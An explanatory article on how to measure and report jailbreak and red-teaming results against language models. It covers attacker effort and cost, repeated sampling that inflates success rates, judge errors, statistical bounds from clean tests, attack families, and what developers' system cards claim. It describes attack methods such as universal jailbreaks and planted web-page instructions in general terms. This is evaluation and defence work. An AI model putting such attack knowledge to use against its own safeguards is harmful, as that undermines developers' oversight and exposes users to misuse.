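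The count alone can't show how rare a leak would be, because the attacks weren't a random sample of all possible ones. The better argument for the filter is that persuading the model doesn't change the code that checks its answers. An attacker could still look for an answer that reveals the secret in a form the code doesn't detect. The evaluator can examine the code for such gaps, which she can't easily do with a model's weights.

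### How much effort does an attack take?

A fair objection is that few real attackers resemble these red teams. Most people who misuse a model have little time or skill, and someone who plants instructions on a web page usually can't watch how the agent responds. Adaptive tests may therefore overstate ordinary risk, and a fixed list of familiar jailbreaks may be closer to what a typical user tries. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) takes up an older principle from computer security, that the importance of a weakness depends on attackers' realistic budgets and incentives.

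Dziemian and colleagues partly agree. Their participants could see the whole conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for, so they describe their rates as an upper bound on vulnerability to single-turn attacks, not as real-world frequencies. But the true vulnerability may be higher, because the rates average over all participants, including beginners, and a skilled attacker could do better than the average. The contest also ruled out longer conversations. On the other hand, the organisers asked for providers' external filters to be switched off, which made attacks easier.

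The objection loses some force because an unskilled attacker can copy an attack that someone else has found. One contestant's template worked in 21 scenarios, and anyone with a copy could have used it without much skill. *AdversariaLLM* (2025), a toolkit for testing models, makes a similar distinction between the resources used to find an attack prompt and those used to sample harmful answers with it, and measures both in queries, elapsed time and computation.

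Attacks can succeed about equally often against two systems but take more effort against one of them. In the experiments of Nasr and colleagues, attacks succeeded in 81% of cases against GPT-5 Mini with one filter and 82% against Llama with another, but the median successful search took 81 queries against the first and 22 against the second. These medians leave out cases where the search never succeeded within its limit of 800 queries. For GPT-5 Mini with one of the prompt-based defences, the median was 73.5 queries, but the search succeeded in only 47% of cases, so the median over all cases would be above 800. Judging how hard a system was to break therefore requires both the success rate and the median.

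Another measure is the time experts need to break a system. The UK AI Security Institute has found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested. For certain types of malicious request, the Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes a 40-fold difference in expert effort between two models released six months apart. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* describes the change as a rise from minutes to several hours. A fixed test on which both models scored near zero would not have shown this improvement.

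The improvement was uneven. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk by Xander Davies of the Institute, jailbreaking recent models from different companies takes from about 30 minutes to about five hours. For requests that companies had put less work into blocking, it could take around ten minutes, even on a model that was otherwise much harder to break. An evaluator who measured the effort needed to get answers to weapons requests couldn't assume the same protection against abusive language. Five hours of work may deter a curious user but not someone with a serious purpose.

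Measuring an attacker's effort in money makes it easier to compare attackers who use different methods. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimates how much an attacker would expect to spend before finding a universal jailbreak. It calls safeguards weak if the cost is below $500, moderate up to $5,000 and strong above that. If testing one candidate costs $2 and one in 400 works, the expected cost is roughly $800. The calculation discounts near-duplicates, so that fifty copies of one successful prompt don't make success seem more common than it is.

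*Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) combines effort and success in one score, reducing the credit for each success by an amount that grows with the square of the number of steps. This corrects the usual practice of counting a success on the first attempt the same as one on the last. But a model that attackers break rarely and quickly could get the same score as one they break often and slowly. A developer who can watch for repeated attempts and suspend accounts would much prefer the second model, so she needs to see the success rate and the effort separately.

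All of these measures depend on the attacker and the methods used. The dollar estimate is for an attacker who works through a given pool of candidate jailbreaks. If someone publishes a better method, the real cost could fall from $6,000 to almost nothing, although the model and its score would not have changed.

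## What can be claimed when a system has passed?

When a model withstands every attack in a test, including one its developer had never seen, the developer will want to cite the result as evidence of safety. She will usually compare the attack success rate with a threshold or with the rate for an earlier version. If the test used a known attack to predict the hidden one, she will also want to compare the two attacks' success rates. These comparisons are valid only if the rates measure the same thing.

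### When are two success rates comparable?

Chouldechova and colleagues set out two conditions that together justify comparing attack success rates. The rates must estimate quantities that are worth comparing (conceptual coherence), and each rate must measure its quantity accurately (measurement validity). They give the example of a medical trial that compares two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on the old one. Enrolling more patients would not fix the comparison, because fewer people die in two years than in three on either drug.

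They found a similar mismatch in a published comparison of jailbreaks. The paper reported that its own method, which varies how randomly the model picks its words, succeeded on 89% of requests to a Llama 2 model, while the gradient-guided search GCG succeeded on 31%. But the paper's method sampled 392 answers to each request and gave the judge the most promising one, whereas GCG got a single answer. If a model complies with a request on only 1% of tries, there is a 98% chance that at least one of 392 tries will succeed (1 − 0.99^392).

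Chouldechova and colleagues sent plain harmful requests, with no jailbreak, to a smaller Llama 2 model 50 times each to see how much repetition alone could achieve. At least one answer counted as a success for 83% of the requests. An earlier study, which also allowed about 50 tries, had reported 88% for the best of 17 jailbreaks on the same model. The five-point gap is approximate because the two studies used different judges. But most of the other jailbreaks had done worse than repetition.

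A test with a hidden attack can easily have the same flaw, because each team decides how often to run its own attack. The table shows the share of requests broken by two hypothetical attacks, assuming tries are independent and equally likely to succeed on every request.

| Tries per request | 1 | 5 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known attack, 30% success per try | 30% | 83% | 99.9% |
| Hidden attack, 5% success per try | 5% | 23% | 64% |

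An evaluator who ran the known attack once and the hidden attack 20 times would compare a 30% chance of success with a 64% chance of at least one success. She would conclude that the known attack was not a conservative estimate, although it is six times as likely to succeed on any one try. The same mistake would make a weak known attack that was run many times look like a safe upper estimate for a stronger hidden attack that was run once.

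When two teams use different numbers of tries per request, their average success rates alone aren't enough to correct for the difference. If one model always complies with a fifth of requests and never with the rest, and another complies with every request a tenth of the time, their success rates with one try per request are 20% and 10%. With 50 tries, they are 20% and 99.5%, so the ranking reverses. Chouldechova and colleagues observed a milder version of this effect when they made a model's word choices more random. The one-try rate stayed near 20% at most settings, but the 49-try rate rose because more requests had a small chance of success. Both teams therefore need to use the same number of tries, or record every attempt so that someone else can recalculate the rates.

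### Errors by the judge

The judge may also treat the two attacks differently. If it makes mistakes at a constant rate, the measured success rate will on average be:

measured rate = (c × true rate) + (w × (1 − true rate))

Here c is the share of real successes that the judge catches, and w is the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. In an example by Chouldechova and colleagues, attacks truly succeed half the time on each of two models, and the judge labels 80% of each model's answers correctly. Yet the measured success rates are 60% on the first model and 46% on the second. These rates would result if the judge had c = 0.90 and w = 0.30 on the first model, and c = 0.76 and w = 0.16 on the second.

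The same thing can happen with two attacks on one model. Attacks that add nonsense strings to a prompt may produce rambling answers that a judge mistakes for compliance. Suppose the judge has the more generous pair of error rates on a known attack of this kind and the stricter pair on a hidden attack. If the known attack truly succeeds 50% of the time and the hidden one 60%, the measured rates will be 60% and 52%. The known attack's measured rate will look like a conservative estimate of the hidden attack's success, although the hidden attack is stronger.

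If c and w for each attack stay the same from model to model, each measured rate is a straight-line function of the true rate, so this error changes the Pearson correlation across models only by adding noise. If the judge's errors vary between models, they can distort both the correlation and the ranking of the models. When Wan and colleagues scored identical answers with eight evaluators, the choice of evaluator changed which model looked more robust in one comparison. They tested only two models and two attacks, so they can't show how common such reversals are.

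Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting the judge's accuracy separately for each model and attack. A red team could do this for a secret attack without publishing the prompts, by having people check a random sample of the answers. The teams should also use the same list of requests, because some lists contain harmless ones. Chouldechova and colleagues examined one published category of requests that were supposed to violate OpenAI's policy on political activities, and judged only one in ten to be a clear violation.

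### How much evidence is a clean result?

If the measurements are sound and no attack succeeds, the developer still has to decide how much safer the model now seems. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, a preprint from July 2026, offers a way to calculate this. Its only author, Bandana Kaur, works at the research arm of a security company.

Suppose an unsafe model gives harmful answers to 0.1% of test prompts and an acceptable model to 0.05%. The evaluator sends 520 prompts, the number in the public collection AdvBench, and sees no harmful answers. An unsafe model would produce this result 59% of the time (0.999^520), and an acceptable model 77% of the time (0.9995^520). The likelihood ratio is the first figure divided by the second, or 0.77, where 1 would mean no evidence. If the evaluator initially thought there was a 50% chance that the model was unsafe, her estimate should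 fall only to 44%.

The same test is much more informative about common failures. The table uses Kaur's assumption that the acceptable model has half the unsafe model's harm rate.

| Harm rate, unsafe against acceptable | Chance that an unsafe model passes 520 prompts | Clean prompts needed to shift the odds tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| 1% against 0.5% | 0.5% | 458 |
| 0.1% against 0.05% | 59% | 4,602 |
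| 0.01% against 0.005% | 95% | 46,049 |

A tenfold shift in the odds would reduce a 50% probability that the model is unsafe to about 9%. At the highest harm rates in the table, one harmful answer among 520 would still be evidence that the model is acceptable, because an unsafe model would typically give about five.

The size of the shift the developer needs depends on how bad it would be to be wrong. In another of Kaur's examples, a regulator considers releasing an unsafe model 100 times as bad as delaying an acceptable one. Starting from even odds, the regulator needs a hundredfold shift, which takes 915 clean prompts in the first row of the table and 92,097 in the last.

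Kaur acknowledges that the mathematics is old and that the harm rates are assumptions. The calculation therefore can't show that a particular model is safe, but it can show before a test begins whether passing would provide much evidence of safety.

### Attacks that break every model

Kaur's argument also applies to skilled attackers and automated searches, whose success rates can be far above 1%. For one run of an attack that fails:

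likelihood ratio = (1 − success rate on unsafe models) ÷ (1 − success rate on acceptable models)

If an attack breaks 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones, a failure has a likelihood ratio of 0.1 ÷ 0.9, or about 0.11, so one failed run cuts the odds that the model is unsafe to a ninth of what they were. If the attack breaks 90% of both kinds, the ratio is 1. Its failures are then unrelated to safety, so a failure doesn't help the evaluator determine which kind of model she has. The same is true of an attack that almost never works on any model.

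A strong attack can therefore provide a conservative estimate when it succeeds and still be uninformative when it fails. To find out whether its failure is informative, the evaluator needs to run it on a model with a known weakness, which Kaur calls a positive control. The owner of a secret attack could publish its success rate on such a model without revealing the method. Kaur writes that laboratories often build suitable models but almost never report the rates. The success rate on acceptable models is harder to estimate, because the evaluator first needs a model she has other reasons to consider acceptable.

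### When prompts are not independent

All these calculations assume that the trials are approximately independent. Collections of harmful prompts rarely meet this condition, because they often contain many prompts written from the same template. If 520 prompts come in groups of 25 and the results within a group correlate at 0.1, the usual correction divides 520 by 1 + (24 × 0.1), which leaves the equivalent of about 153 independent prompts. A clean result would then shift the odds between harm rates of 1% and 0.5% about twofold instead of nearly fourteenfold. Kaur describes this use of the correction as a rough approximation, but any positive correlation weakens the evidence from a clean result.

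The number of messages can be even more misleading when a person adapts an attack as they go. An expert who sends 100 messages, each based on the reply to the last, has carried out one trial. For a second trial, another person would have to start from the beginning without seeing the first person's notes.

### Counting attack families

For attacks that nobody has tried, the most useful unit is usually the family, because prompts from one family share a method that the defence may stop completely. Suppose an evaluator draws 11 families independently and at random from all those that attackers might use, and every one fails. If a share s of all families would succeed, the chance of this result is (1 − s)^11. Setting the chance to 5% gives the largest share that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence:

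s = 1 − 0.05^(1/11) = 0.24

If all 11 attack families tested fail, up to 24% of families might still succeed (at 95% confidence), however many prompts the evaluator used from each. Extra prompts make her more certain that each tested family really failed, but they don't increase the number of families tested. If she used 1,000 prompts per family and treated all 11,000 as independent, she would calculate an upper bound of 0.03%, nearly 900 times too low.

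| Families tested, all unsuccessful | 1 | 5 | 11 | 30 | 59 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper bound on the share that would succeed | 95% | 45% | 24% | 10% | 5% |

A system can have a severe weakness even when the evaluator's bound is correct, because an attacker needs only one attack that works. Only two of Fang and colleagues' 30 attacks broke GPT-OSS-120B on more than half of requests, and a random choice of 11 would miss both 39% of the time. The evaluator would then conclude that at most 24% of attacks are this successful, which is true because the actual share is 7%.

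The bound also depends on what counts as a separate family. HarmBench's trained defence almost stopped GCG and six related attacks but barely reduced the success of a branching search. If all seven had failed completely, counting them as separate families would give an upper bound of 35%, and counting them as one would give 95%. An evaluator should therefore decide how to group attacks before seeing the results.

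### Why new attacks may come from a different population

The hardest assumption to justify is that the evaluator draws at random from all the families of attack that attackers might use. She can draw only from methods she knows, and the developer has probably read about most of them. The defence is best prepared for these attacks, so they may fail more often than later ones. Attackers who study the defence also choose methods that work against it.

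Some families of attacks become possible only when models change. For example, instructions planted in a web page became a serious threat once models could read web pages and act on what they found, so no random sample of earlier attacks would have included them.

*A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (Gaikwad, 2026) describes a similar gap in the harms that evaluators look for. A benchmark measures how thoroughly an attacker searches a set of harms that the benchmark's developers chose in advance, so even a perfect search can't find a harm outside that set. Gaikwad prompted a current open-weight model in other languages and found harms that English benchmarks missed.

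Kaur shows mathematically that a clean result on prompts from one population puts no limit on the harm rate in another unless the evaluator assumes some connection between them. Kaur also compared AdvBench and HarmBench prompts with 9,089 real user messages. On one measure of shared wording, benchmark prompts had an average similarity of 0.18 to one another but only 0.057 to the real messages. The messages came from ordinary use, so the comparison doesn't show whether the benchmarks resemble real attacks. Kaur knows of no large public collection of such attacks.

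An evaluator can calculate how much her conclusion depends on the assumption. If four-fifths of future families resemble the 11 she tested and the rest are new, the upper bound of 24% applies to the first group, and she has no bound below 100% for the second. The bound for all future families is then 0.8 × 24% + 0.2 × 100%, or 39%, and it rises to 100% if all of them are new.

### Guidance and safety cases

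Official guidance mostly treats red teaming as necessary but insufficient. In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio and colleagues warn that red teams with limited access or resources often miss weaknesses. Results also depend on who is on the team, what instructions they receive and how many rounds they attempt. According to the report, no established process exists for checking a developer's decision that a risk is acceptable before release. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* calls red teaming a pillar of risk assessment but notes that red teams sometimes miss vulnerabilities.

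The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* gives developers a five-step procedure. They should state what the safeguards must prevent and which attackers they have in mind, describe the safeguards, gather evidence that these work, plan regular reassessments, and then decide whether the evidence and the plan are sufficient. The Institute wants outsiders to gather some of the evidence or review it. It recommends reassessment because new jailbreaks can weaken safeguards that were adequate at release, so a pass is valid only until the next reassessment is due.

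A developer can present such evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) sketches one for a hypothetical developer who has to show that misuse of a model does not raise the risk of large-scale harm above a threshold. The developer divides this claim into smaller, testable ones. As the AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* explains, the developer uses red teaming to estimate how much effort attackers need to evade the safeguards.

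The argument therefore relies on the assumption that the red team's effort predicts the effort needed by attackers, who may know a quicker method. The example partly allows for this by requiring that the developer be able to notice a rising risk and change the deployment before the risk crosses the threshold. It arbitrarily allows one month for this. If someone published a jailbreak that took far less effort, the original estimate would immediately be wrong, and the safety case would hold only if the developer responded in time.

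### What companies report

Developers publish their test results in system cards, documents that accompany a model's release. In its July 2026 card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI reports defeating a known attack but failing to defeat undisclosed ones. Its automated search for universal jailbreaks used more than 700,000 hours of processor time. OpenAI tested the best one on CyberGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks. With blocking switched off, the model completed 83.0% of the tasks with the jailbreak and 83.6% without it, so the jailbreak barely reduced the model's ability. With the safeguards on, the success rate was 10.0% at first and 0% after OpenAI added protections.

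The UK AI Security Institute then attacked the system over several rounds and reported its jailbreaks so that OpenAI could improve the defences. It found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity requests in every round so far, often within hours. OpenAI worked to block the reported jailbreaks before release, but the Institute expects further testing to find similar ones. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) had reported in May that the Institute's team took about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest chatbot at the time.

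OpenAI's 0% therefore applies only to an attack that OpenAI already knew and had worked to stop. It did not predict that the Institute's attacks would fail too. The Institute's results are also limited as a forecast, because its testers could see the monitor's reasoning and how the system's filters classified each message. Ordinary attackers can't see either, so they may need much longer.

An independent test of GPT-5.6 Sol, the version used in OpenAI's jailbreak test, had a more favourable result. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, reports no universal jailbreak below an estimated cost of $14,000 for GPT-5.6 Sol or Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Attackers broke models from two other companies for under $300 each. These results are consistent with the Institute's findings because the attackers used different methods and had different access.

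Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 concludes that breaking the company's cybersecurity safeguards is "extremely difficult (though not impossible)". The conclusion draws on an external bug bounty and on tests by the UK AI Security Institute, other outside testers and Anthropic's own staff. According to Quartz (2026), Anthropic said that thousands of hours of attacks before launch had found no universal jailbreak. That result does not rule out a narrow jailbreak, which works on only a few requests. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* discusses an alleged narrow jailbreak for cyber tasks that preceded a US government shutdown of the model days after its launch. If the allegation is correct, Anthropic's statement about universal jailbreaks can still be true, but a customer might easily have read it as ruling out narrow ones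 too.

### A reporting checklist

Readers can judge such claims only if they know how the test worked. Kaur reviewed nine public disclosures by leading developers and found only one result that gave the exact numbers of both harmful outcomes and trials. Even exact numbers can be ambiguous. Anthropic reported that Claude 2 gave a harmful answer to four of 328 prompts, but Anthropic had sampled five answers to each prompt, so readers can't calculate what share of the answers were harmful.

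Kaur's reporting template includes the success rate of held-out attack families. The checklist below adds the details a reader needs to interpret a hidden-attack test, and applies them to OpenAI's account of the UK AI Security Institute's work on GPT-5.6.

| What to report | Why it matters | The Institute's tests of GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| What the organiser hid, from whom and until when | Secrecy from trainers tests the defence, while secrecy from forecasters tests the prediction | OpenAI learned of the jailbreaks through the Institute's reports |
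| How many families, and how the team chose them | Limits what a clean result can show about other families | Not stated |
| Tries per request, time spent and unit of counting | Rates with different numbers of tries are not comparable | Often hours per jailbreak, with no count of tries |
| The attackers' access | Extra access can make an attack easier | Monitor's reasoning, policy wording and filter labels |
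| The judge's errors for each attack | Different errors can reverse a comparison | Not stated |
| Success on a model with a known weakness | Shows whether a failure would be informative | Not stated |
| Changes to the defence after the test | An attack is no longer hidden once the developer has trained against it | OpenAI worked to block the reported jailbreaks |
| Which sense of prediction | Correlation, rank, conservative estimate and transfer need different evidence | The Institute expects similar jailbreaks but gives no rate |

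The report should also count incomplete runs separately. *GreyZone* (2026), a benchmark for attacks on agents, points out that a timeout or an undelivered attack does not show that the system resisted. If 100 of 520 attempts never reached the model, a finding of no successful attacks is based on at most 420 trials.

The last row of the table affects the wording most. A claim that one attack gives a conservative estimate of another should include the size of the shortfall for any exceptions, and a claim that the two correlate should list the models.

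In an invented example, a developer who followed the checklist tested 11 published attack families, none of them used in training. She could report that all 11 failed on 200 requests with 20 tries each, and that the same attacks broke an unprotected copy of the model on 70% of the requests. If the 11 were a random sample of published families, she could also claim with 95% confidence that at most 24% of published families would succeed. She could not extend that figure to unpublished families.
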